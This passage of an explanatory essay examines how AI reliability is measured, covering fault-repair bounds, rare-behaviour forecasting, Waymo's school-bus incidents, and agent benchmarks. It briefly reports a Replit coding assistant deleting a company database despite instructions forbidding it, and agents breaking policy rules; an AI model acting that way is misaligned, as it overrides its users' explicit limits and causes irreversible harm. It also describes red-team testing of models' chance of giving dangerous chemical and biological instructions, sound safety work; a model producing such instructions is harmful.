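| 1,000,000 tasks | 99% | 1 |

The faults that add most to the expected failure rate are rare enough to have escaped developers so far but common enough to cause failures soon. Developers have almost certainly found the more frequent faults, and the rarer ones, though almost certainly still there, seldom cause failures. If an agent started with 100 faults, its expected failure rate would be at most about 0.37% after 10,000 tasks and 0.037% after 100,000.

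A program reaches the bound only if all its faults have the same failure rate and that rate is 1/T. When rates vary as widely as Adams found, the program's failure rate is below the bound. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the faults' rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude, the bound is about four times too high. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they derive a less pessimistic limit from a more realistic distribution of rates.

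They also compared the original bound with records of real failures. In an experiment with 31 known faults, most of the times to the next failure exceeded the bound. Only one fell far short, and it came from a fault that a correction had introduced. Telephone switches also sometimes did worse than the bound, apparently when the manufacturer installed them at new sites where people used them differently.

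The bound is not reassuring if there are a huge number of faults. Suppose a model has a million faults, each of which causes a failure once in a billion tasks, for a total failure rate of 0.1%. In 10,000 tasks, developers see about ten failures and repair ten faults, which lowers the rate to 0.099999%. Bishop and Bloomfield conclude that in the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, testing and correction do not change the failure rate at all.

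This makes the dispute about language models testable. If a limited number of faults cause most failures, as the piecemeal view implies, the same failure modes should recur until someone fixes them, and repairing the faults should steadily lower the failure rate. If there are a vast number of faults, each of which rarely causes a failure, almost every failure will be new and fixing them one by one will barely lower the failure rate, as the systematic-gap view predicts. But a model with a million such faults could still be reliable if its overall failure rate were only 0.1%.

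### Where language models break the assumptions

Language models violate all three of Bishop and Bloomfield's assumptions to some extent. Because retraining can have side effects, a repair can change the rates of other failures and introduce new ones. The theory partly allows for this. The limit for a new fault is 1/(e(T − c)), where c is the time of the correction that introduced it, and in a program that runs for years this soon becomes almost the same as the limit for an original fault. But a company that replaces its model every few months introduces many new faults at once, then replaces the model again before anyone has used it for long. Pan and colleagues recommend treating every update as a repair, including updates that a self-improving system makes to itself, and comparing the failures recorded before and after each one.

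The mix of tasks changes too. Bishop and Bloomfield show that when people start using a program in a new way, the relevant T starts again from almost zero for that use. In ordinary software this averages out once people have tried all the main uses. It may not with language models, because people give better models harder tasks. A model's failure rate can then stay the same for years even though the model has improved at every task it did at the start.

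People also don't notice every failure. A lawyer who relies on an invented court case may not discover it for months, and many users never report the errors they find. If a fault has to cause d failures before someone corrects it, the bound becomes Nd/(eT). If users report one error in 50, d is about 50 even when the developer fixes every reported error.

N is the hardest quantity to obtain. Engineers can estimate the number of faults in a conventional program from its length, using earlier programs as a guide. A trained model has no comparable lines of code, and a count of its failure modes depends mostly on how the failures are sorted.

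The 3/n rule is cruder, but it is safer for language models because it avoids these difficulties. It requires only a fixed version of the model and a fair sample of its outputs, not a count of faults or a theory of repair.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Some behaviours are so harmful that a company wants to know about them even if they occur once in 100,000 requests. A test of 1,000 requests will usually produce none, and from the 3/n rule we can then conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from the same test by measuring how close each request came to producing the behaviour.

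For each request, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply will show the behaviour. A request that the model refuses 99 times out of 100 has an elicitation probability of 1%, although a single try would probably look safe. If n requests have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and each gets one reply, the chance that at least one reply shows the behaviour is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

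The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each request is very unlikely to fail. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 50,000 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is 86%.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the highest elicitation probabilities, since most of the risk often comes from a few requests. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then plot each score against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory suggests these points should lie close to a straight line. The researchers extend this line to estimate the score of the worst request in 10,000 or 100,000.

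To check the forecasts, they had a language model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these requests to forecast the probability of failure on the worst request in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000.

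Some forecasts missed by much more. The average error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores, not only the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were also too low, and so falsely reassuring, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one exact harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but often tiny. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled many replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for useful instructions. The predictions were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

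So a company can use the forecasts to tell that a rare behaviour will probably appear, but not to get a precise rate. The forecasts also depend on later requests resembling those in the test, and Jones and colleagues note that attackers adapt and users find new applications. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, well short of the billions of requests that large providers handle. Someone also has to name a behaviour before measuring it, so the method can't be used to predict a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

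### Waymo and the school buses

Public records rarely contain both a list of a system's failures and a good measure of how much the system is used, but they do for Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company. Like language models, Waymo's software relies on deep learning, and developers repair it in much the same way.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that was letting students off, then drove around it. US drivers have to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency had only one report, but Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week, so it thought it likely that similar incidents had happened before.

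Waymo gave its explanation that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a long-standing feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way and should move on. This was a regression caused by a change to a different part of the system. If Waymo's account is right, the first 100 million miles can't be used to estimate how often the failure occurred, because the software that caused it did not yet exist.

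Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 during the school year, and according to The Robot Report, five of them came after Waymo had told the district that software updates would solve the problem. One in January 2026 had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a message asking a remote human assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

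In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations the agency had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

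These facts show that the repair did not end the violations, but not whether it made them rarer. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the new inquiry came almost a year later. Suppose that NHTSA had found 40 violations in those nine weeks and 60 in the next 35 weeks of school. Most would have come after the repair, yet the number per week would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.7. Waymo's weekly mileage also doubled, so the fall per mile would have been larger still. Schools may also have started to check their buses' cameras more carefully. Calculating a proper rate would require the number of stopped school buses the cars met, which the recall report doesn't include.

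### New failure modes and a low crash rate

For crashes, the amount of use is public. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
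| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but the crash data come from reports the law requires it to send to NHTSA, and other researchers can repeat the analysis. The human rates involve more judgment. Waymo adjusts them for the streets where its cars drive most, and raises the injury rate because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without the increase for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would still be almost four times Waymo's.

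The rarest crashes leave the most uncertainty. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious injuries in three areas, meaning that it had no such crashes there. The 3/n rule shows how much weight each of these results can bear:

| Area | Miles | Upper bound on Waymo's rate, per million miles | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
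| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The evidence is strong in Los Angeles. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove, so Waymo could have had none by luck.

Waymo's cars kept failing in new ways as these miles accumulated. In January 2026 one struck and injured a child, which led to the investigation *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). In May the company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. NHTSA noted that Waymo had by then temporarily restricted driving in bad weather. A month later, Waymo recalled 3,871 systems because cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed, according to *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

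Over roughly the same period, Waymo's overall safety record relative to human drivers did not get worse. Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries after about 170 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported 94% after 220 million, and the latest figure is 95%. The differences are too small to show improvement, but the figures rule out a large decline in relative safety.

This combination is unsurprising in a large fleet. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, so a failure mode that occurs once in 50 million miles would turn up about every three months. Each time, it might lead to headlines and a recall. Yet even if every incident caused an injury, this failure mode would add only 0.02 incidents per million miles, compared with 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers.

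The low crash rate doesn't cover every failure on the list. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in the crash figures, and the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where the construction-zone failures happened. Critics could reasonably say that any licensed driver should be able to handle a stopped school bus, a flooded road and a closed lane, and that failing at all three points to a general weakness. If the cars have such a weakness, it has not made them crash more often than people do on city streets. But the crash rate doesn't show whether they pass stopped school buses more often than people do.

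## How the reliability of language models is measured

Researchers have to estimate the reliability of language models from tests, because there is no public record of how many requests people send to chatbots and how many of the replies are wrong. Waymo, by contrast, publishes its miles as well as its crashes, which makes its crash rate informative.

The usual test gives a model each task once and reports the share it gets right. That score doesn't measure whether the model would pass the same tasks on another run or with different wording, or whether it can tell when it has failed. It also counts all failures equally, so an agent gets zero for a task whether it writes a date in the wrong format or deletes a company's database. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which an assistant made by the coding company Replit deleted such a database despite instructions forbidding it.

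### Eight attempts at the same request

τ-bench, the customer-service test for which Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, measures how often an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts at a task. The agent works for an online shop or an airline. It talks to a customer played by another language model, looks up records, and changes orders or bookings under a written policy.

GPT-4o, the best model tested, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the average chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was under 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had a 61% chance of success on every task, and 61% if it always solved the same 61% of tasks. The actual figure lies between these, so GPT-4o could do some tasks nearly every time and others only sometimes.

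This result fits the view that language models are systematically unreliable better than the view that failures can be fixed one by one. A shop that saw the agent handle a return correctly could not count on it to handle the same return correctly for the next customer. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and τ-bench itself had problems.

### Wrong answer keys

In 2025 Alejandro Cuadron and colleagues checked the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and found errors in 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. If the benchmark marked correct results wrong on all 24, a perfect agent would score 52%.

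A wrong answer key is especially misleading in a dispute about reliability because it causes a failure that repeats on every run and that a better model can't fix. Someone who saw model after model fail the same 24 tasks might conclude that agents had reached a permanent limit.

Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on all 50 tasks with their results on the 26 sound ones. Accuracy was significantly higher on the sound tasks. Agents also seemed better at judging their own success, because an agent that correctly says it has succeeded on a faulty task looks overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, and removing faulty tasks can even lower it, because an agent that gets the same incorrect mark on every run of a task counts as perfectly consistent.

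In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Joshua Vendrow and colleagues looked for faulty questions and answer keys in 15 popular benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics and reading. They gave the questions to several leading models, checked by hand every question on which any model disagreed with the answer key, and corrected or removed the faulty ones. This procedure finds errors that penalise models unfairly, but it can miss an error in the key when all the models give the same wrong answer.

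Many of the apparent failures disappeared on the corrected tests, which favours the piecemeal view because it leaves fewer failures that might need a general explanation. But every leading model still got some elementary questions wrong. Some of these errors followed patterns that nobody had described before. For example, when a question asked which of two events happened second, some models often named the one that happened first. This pattern supports neither view by itself, because the weakness had not shown up in average scores but is narrow enough for developers to test and train against.

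A test can't measure high reliability if many answers in its key are wrong. If 2% of them are wrong, a model that gets 99.9% of questions right will score about 98%, and one that gets 99% right will score about 97%. Most of the errors recorded for both models will be errors in the key.

### The claim that larger models became less reliable

In September 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues published *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* in *Nature*. The paper compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. The newer models were larger, and their developers had trained them further to follow instructions.

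Zhou and colleagues called the newer models less reliable even though they gave more right answers. Early models often avoided a question, for example by changing the subject, whereas later ones tended to give a plausible wrong answer. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones. The newer models also improved most on hard questions and still made errors on easy ones, so users could not safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty.

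Whether a new model is less reliable than an old one can depend on whether avoiding a question counts as a failure. Suppose the old model answers 30% of questions correctly, avoids 60% and gets 10% wrong, while the new one answers 60% correctly, avoids 5% and gets 35% wrong. The failure rate fell from 70% to 40% if avoiding a question counts as a failure, but rose from 10% to 35% if only wrong answers count.

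The paper found that models got some easy questions wrong, which supports the systematic-gap view for the models of that time. The claim in its title is a poor guide to later models, because the newest model it tested was GPT-4 and none of its models had learned to reason at length before answering. The shift from avoiding questions to guessing depends on training as well as size, since developers can reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know. The paper's 2024 results also included some evidence against the systematic-gap view. Larger models with more training were less sensitive to how people worded a question, although some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty.

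### Twelve measures for agents

Rabanser and colleagues took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. Engineers in those industries ask whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether anyone can tell when it will fail, and how much harm a failure does. The researchers turned these questions into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1:

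| Dimension | Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether the runs take their actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy falls when tools time out or return errors |
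| Robustness | Environment | How much accuracy falls when data formats or tool names change |
| Robustness | Wording | How much accuracy falls when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | How far stated confidence is from the result of each task |
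| Safety | Compliance | How many tasks the agent finishes without breaking a rule |
| Safety | Harm | How serious the violations are when they happen |

An agent can have good calibration but poor discrimination. For example, an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check, because it is the same for failures and successes.

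The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because rare disasters would barely lower an average. For example, an agent that does serious harm on one task in 100 and none on the others would score 0.99 for safety.

### How outcome consistency works

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, the variance of its result is p(1 − p). This is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the outcome consistency score:

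1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

| Chance of success on each run | Outcome consistency | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6.25% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 65.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |

Outcome consistency gives the same score to an agent that succeeds 10% of the time as to one that succeeds 90% of the time, and an agent that always fails scores 1. This is deliberate, since the measure is meant to separate reliability from capability, and a steady failure is easier to plan for than an erratic one. But readers also need the agent's accuracy to interpret the score.

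In practice, the score for each task comes from only five runs, so it can take just three values: 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one differs from the rest, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Using the observed success rate in place of p raises the score by 4p(1 − p)/5 on average, which makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent whose results were coin tosses would score about 0.2 instead of 0.

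### Two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps.

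Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero for models that allow it. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Another language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

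Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, much less than accuracy did. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Behind this average, some measures improved and others did not:

- Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time.
- Agents usually chose similar actions on each run but took them in different orders, and their costs varied a lot, especially on GAIA.
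- Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed.
- Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
- Newer models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

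Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more. Another possible reason is that a small model that always fails a hard task gets a perfect consistency score for it, while a larger model that solves it half the time gets zero despite being more useful for that task.

The sensitivity to wording is the best evidence here for the systematic-gap view, because a model that succeeds on one version of a request may fail on another. But calibration and rule-following have improved, and Rabanser and colleagues think developers may have trained for these properties on purpose. If so, targeted work can improve parts of reliability, as the piecemeal view would predict, though this work addresses general properties rather than individual failures.

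### How much the small gains depend on the scoring

The finding that reliability has lagged behind accuracy partly reflects how outcome consistency is calculated. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 10% to 90% on every task. Its pass^4 rises from nearly zero to 65.6%, but its outcome consistency is 0.64 both before and after. At a success rate of 50%, its consistency is zero. As agents go from rarely solving hard tasks to sometimes solving them, their measured consistency will therefore show no progress, or even a decline.

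An agent with high enough accuracy must also be consistent across repeated attempts at the same tasks. If its average accuracy a is above one half, its average outcome consistency must be at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is only 0.36 at 80% accuracy, which still allows very erratic behaviour, but it rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that sufficient capability makes separate measures of reliability redundant. For repeated attempts at the same tasks, the objection holds as accuracy approaches 100%, since an agent that never fails is consistent. It is less convincing for tasks outside the test, and it doesn't address the cost of a run or the harm that failures can do even at 99% accuracy.

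The measure of predictability also depends on accuracy, although the researchers describe their measures as independent of it. For predictability, the overall index uses only the Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that succeeds half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.75, while one that succeeds 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores about 0.95. Both agents state the same confidence whether they succeed or fail, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from accuracy.

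The weights are also a choice. Consistency is a third of the index, and the outcome is a third of consistency, so getting the same result each time counts for only a ninth of an agent's overall score. Reaching the right answer by different steps lowers the score. This makes sense for a bank that has to audit every step, but not for someone who wants an answer to a research question. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other choices are possible and suggest leaving out the measures of actions when the work is open-ended and creative.

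Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do. With 26 airline tasks, each task counts for almost four percentage points, and the margin of error for an agent that solves 80% of them is about 15 points either way. Running each task five times does little to reduce that margin. The researchers also used only one agent program for each benchmark, and another program might have made the same models more or less consistent.

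These results are good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different speeds, but weaker evidence that reliability has plateaued, because the overall score would change slowly even if agents were becoming much more useful.

### How Humanity's First Exam chose its questions

The tasks in GAIA and τ-bench are often hard, and many people would accept that an agent sometimes fails them. Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead measured consistency on tasks that most people find easy.

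The researchers wrote 500 trial questions based on social-media posts in which people had shared simple errors by new models. Questions under broad headings such as "visual perception" tested several skills at once, so the researchers sorted the questions into 23 narrower skills, such as counting objects or following a rule about symbols, and wrote new questions for each.

A new question had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to fail. At least one of five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) also had to fail it on at least one of four attempts. This process produced 321 questions in May and June 2026, and 136 of them became the starting points of the final test.

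Each of the 136 starting questions belongs to a family of four, so the test has 544 questions. The other three in each family change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. DeepMind keeps 432 of the questions private so that companies can't train on them.

The test includes only questions that at least one model failed, which biases it against models. This filter is looser than it may seem, because the models had 20 chances to get each question wrong. A question that each of the five models failed 5% of the time would have a 64% chance of qualifying. The test therefore probably includes some questions that models nearly always get right, as well as some they nearly always get wrong.

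### What family pass^4 requires

The main score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on all four attempts at each, for 16 correct answers in total. It combines repeating a question with changing it, two tests that researchers usually run separately.

A model answered every question six times, with no web search or code. The pass^k formula calculates the score for four attempts by averaging over all 15 ways to choose four of the six answers. If one answer is wrong, only five of those choices exclude it, so a single wrong answer among a family's 24 cuts the family's score from 100% to 33%. Two wrong answers to the same question cut it to 7%, and three cut it to zero.

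Family pass@4, by contrast, counts a family as solved if at least one of the model's 16 answers is right. A model that was right only a quarter of the time would still pass 99% of families. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between this score and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap. Among 12 representative models, the lowest family pass@4 was 98.5%, so the gap is nearly equal to 100% minus family pass^4 and adds almost no information.

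### What the 18 models scored

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single attempt and scored 100% on family pass@4. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%. Faisal gives scores for individual models:

| Model | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 | 18.6% |

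The scores have a margin of error because 136 families are a small sample. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), the researchers estimated this margin by drawing families at random from the test 10,000 times and recalculating the score each time. They drew whole families because errors on related questions tend to occur together. For a score like Astra's, the margin is roughly four points either way, so a small difference between two leading models is weak evidence that one is more reliable.

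No model answered every question correctly, even though the questions are easy and each model had solved almost every family of questions at least once. Supporters of the systematic-gap view can fairly cite this result, because each model had nearly all the tested skills, at least in some form, but could not apply them every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of questions right on a single attempt. With the same chance of success on every question, it would have given 16 right answers in a row only about 70% of the time. Its family pass^4 was much higher, at 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a few families.

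Astra's errors all came from between 11 and 15 of the 136 families, and it made none in the other 121 or more. It answered each of 544 questions six times, and got about 72 of the 3,264 answers wrong. On family pass^4, it lost the equivalent of 10.3 families. Under the counting formula, a family with any wrong answer loses between two-thirds and all of its score, so 10.3 lost families correspond to 11 to 15 families with errors.

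This favours the piecemeal view, at least for the best model. A developer could read through 15 families in an afternoon and look for the missing skill behind each one. However, the errors within those families were intermittent. Astra got about five to seven of the 24 questions in an affected family wrong, and around three-quarters right. A user who tried one of these tasks once would probably see Astra succeed and might wrongly trust it the next time.

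Weaker models made errors in more families. Gemini 4 Carbon lost credit equivalent to about 27 families, so between 27 and 39 families contained at least one error. For the weakest model, most families would contain at least one. A leading model's failures may therefore be few enough to repair one at a time, even while cheaper models, which many people use, have too many.

### Errors in reading pictures

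Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. Rojas reports that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture, and 23% from miscounting objects.

This is partly because 316 of the 544 questions, or 58%, include a picture. If pictures made no difference, those questions would account for about 58% of the errors. They account for at least 73%, so models got picture questions wrong at least about twice as often as text questions. A user who never sends pictures would see far fewer of these failures, and one who uses a model to read diagrams would see more.

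Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. This suggests that models miss details when they process a picture, and that reasoning can't restore them. It supports the idea that many failures share a cause, though better image processing might remove that cause.

The ban on code and other tools makes the results easier to interpret, because they reflect the model alone, but less like actual use. Some products let a model enlarge part of a picture or count with a program, so their users may see fewer errors than the test results suggest. Kelly and colleagues also chose single questions over longer tasks to make the results easier to interpret, so their scores don't show how the models would do as agents.

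DeepMind is looking for harder questions. Until 15 December 2026, anyone can compete for a share of $50,000 in prizes by submitting everyday questions that current models get wrong. Nobody can tell how often models fail from the winning questions, or from critics' published examples, without knowing how many other questions people tried.

### How often people slip

Kelly and colleagues describe their questions as ones on which people expect perfect consistency, though people don't achieve it themselves. Four people answered the starting questions, and a question stayed in the test only if at least three of them got it right. Even so, Faisal reports that the four averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt. The top five models scored 96% to 98%.

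DeepMind's selection of questions favored the people, but the best models still scored higher. DeepMind dropped questions that two or more of the four people got wrong, which raises the human average, and kept only questions that some model had failed, which lowers the models' scores. The people may have scored lower because they answered quickly or carelessly, and because some of the questions are less clear than they look. If the 90.8% covers the same 136 starting questions, more than a third of them received a wrong answer from one of the four people.

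No published figure shows how people would do on family pass^4, because each person answered only once. If each attempt had an independent 9.2% chance of error, a person would give 16 right answers in a row about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, because their errors would fall mostly on the harder questions. They would also remember their earlier answers, unlike a model starting a new conversation.

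GAIA has a similar baseline, published in 2023. People got 92% of its questions right, again on one attempt. The baseline doesn't show whether the same people would get the same questions right a month later.

Researchers have measured how consistently experts in some professions repeat their own judgments. In 2012 Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 72 fingerprint examiners 25 pairs of prints that they had judged about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints matched and 90% of their decisions that they did not, which are called exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive". The examiners repeated none of their four false matches but 30% of their false exclusions. Experts therefore make both random and repeatable errors on the same evidence.

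The comparison with people weakens one argument for the systematic-gap view. If the best models make fewer slips on easy questions than people do, the slips alone can't show that models lack a general ability that people have. But the models' errors can still do harm, because people may not expect them. People usually slip in ways that their colleagues expect, such as losing count of a long row, and they often notice and correct themselves. A model may miscount four mugs after solving a difficult geometry problem, and a colleague who has just watched it do so has little reason to check its count.

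For a fair human baseline, people would answer new versions of the same questions on several days, without seeing their earlier answers, and could say when they were unsure. Researchers could then compare how often people and models fail, and how well someone who knows their first answer to a question can predict the second.

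## Long tasks and systems built from fallible models

Occasional mistakes on easy questions do more damage when a task takes hundreds of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 500 steps, the chance is below 1%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, occur at a constant rate, and are never corrected.

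Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this argument to tokens in a 2023 talk, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He argued that if every token has some chance of taking an answer off course, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. This is an ambitious version of the systematic-gap view, because it blames the way language models produce text, which fixing particular failures can't change.

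The reply starts from the same formula. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task that an agent completes with success rate s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. With a 1% error rate, an agent completes 69 steps half the time. Halving the error rate doubles that to 138:

| Errors per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 34 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 |
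| 0.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 |

A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.5% looks small on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that such tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing even as the length of the tasks models can finish grows quickly.

Agents can also correct mistakes. A model that writes "13 × 7 is 81, no, 91" reaches the right answer despite producing a wrong token, so LeCun's version of the argument fails for any model that checks its own work. If an agent catches nine in ten of its mistakes before they do harm, a 1% error rate effectively becomes 0.1%, and the agent has an even chance of completing 693 steps rather than 69. Programming agents can catch mistakes by running tests on their code. But an agent that pays the wrong supplier may notice only after the money has been sent.

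### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out many steps in a row, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without an error in less than half of its runs.

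The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. When the history contained no mistakes, very large models still made almost none at turn 100. They made more as the share of mistakes in the history increased. A model that has learned to continue text may also continue a pattern of errors. Because earlier errors make later ones more likely, errors are not independent, and long tasks are harder than the simple formula implies.

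Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more additions in one answer. Sinha and colleagues measured the most additions each model could do in one answer and still be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that answered directly managed no more than six. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error in every 10,000 additions. Real work involves more kinds of steps than looking up and adding numbers, so these counts don't carry over to it.

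Making a task longer can also make its early steps harder. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave the small model Qwen3-8B chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Each 48-step chain began with the same 24 steps as a matching 24-step chain. The model got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did about 31 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain grew to 96.

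Much of this loss seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. If so, developers could avoid some of it by giving a model only the input it needs for the next few steps.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it is predicted to succeed four times out of five. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the results.

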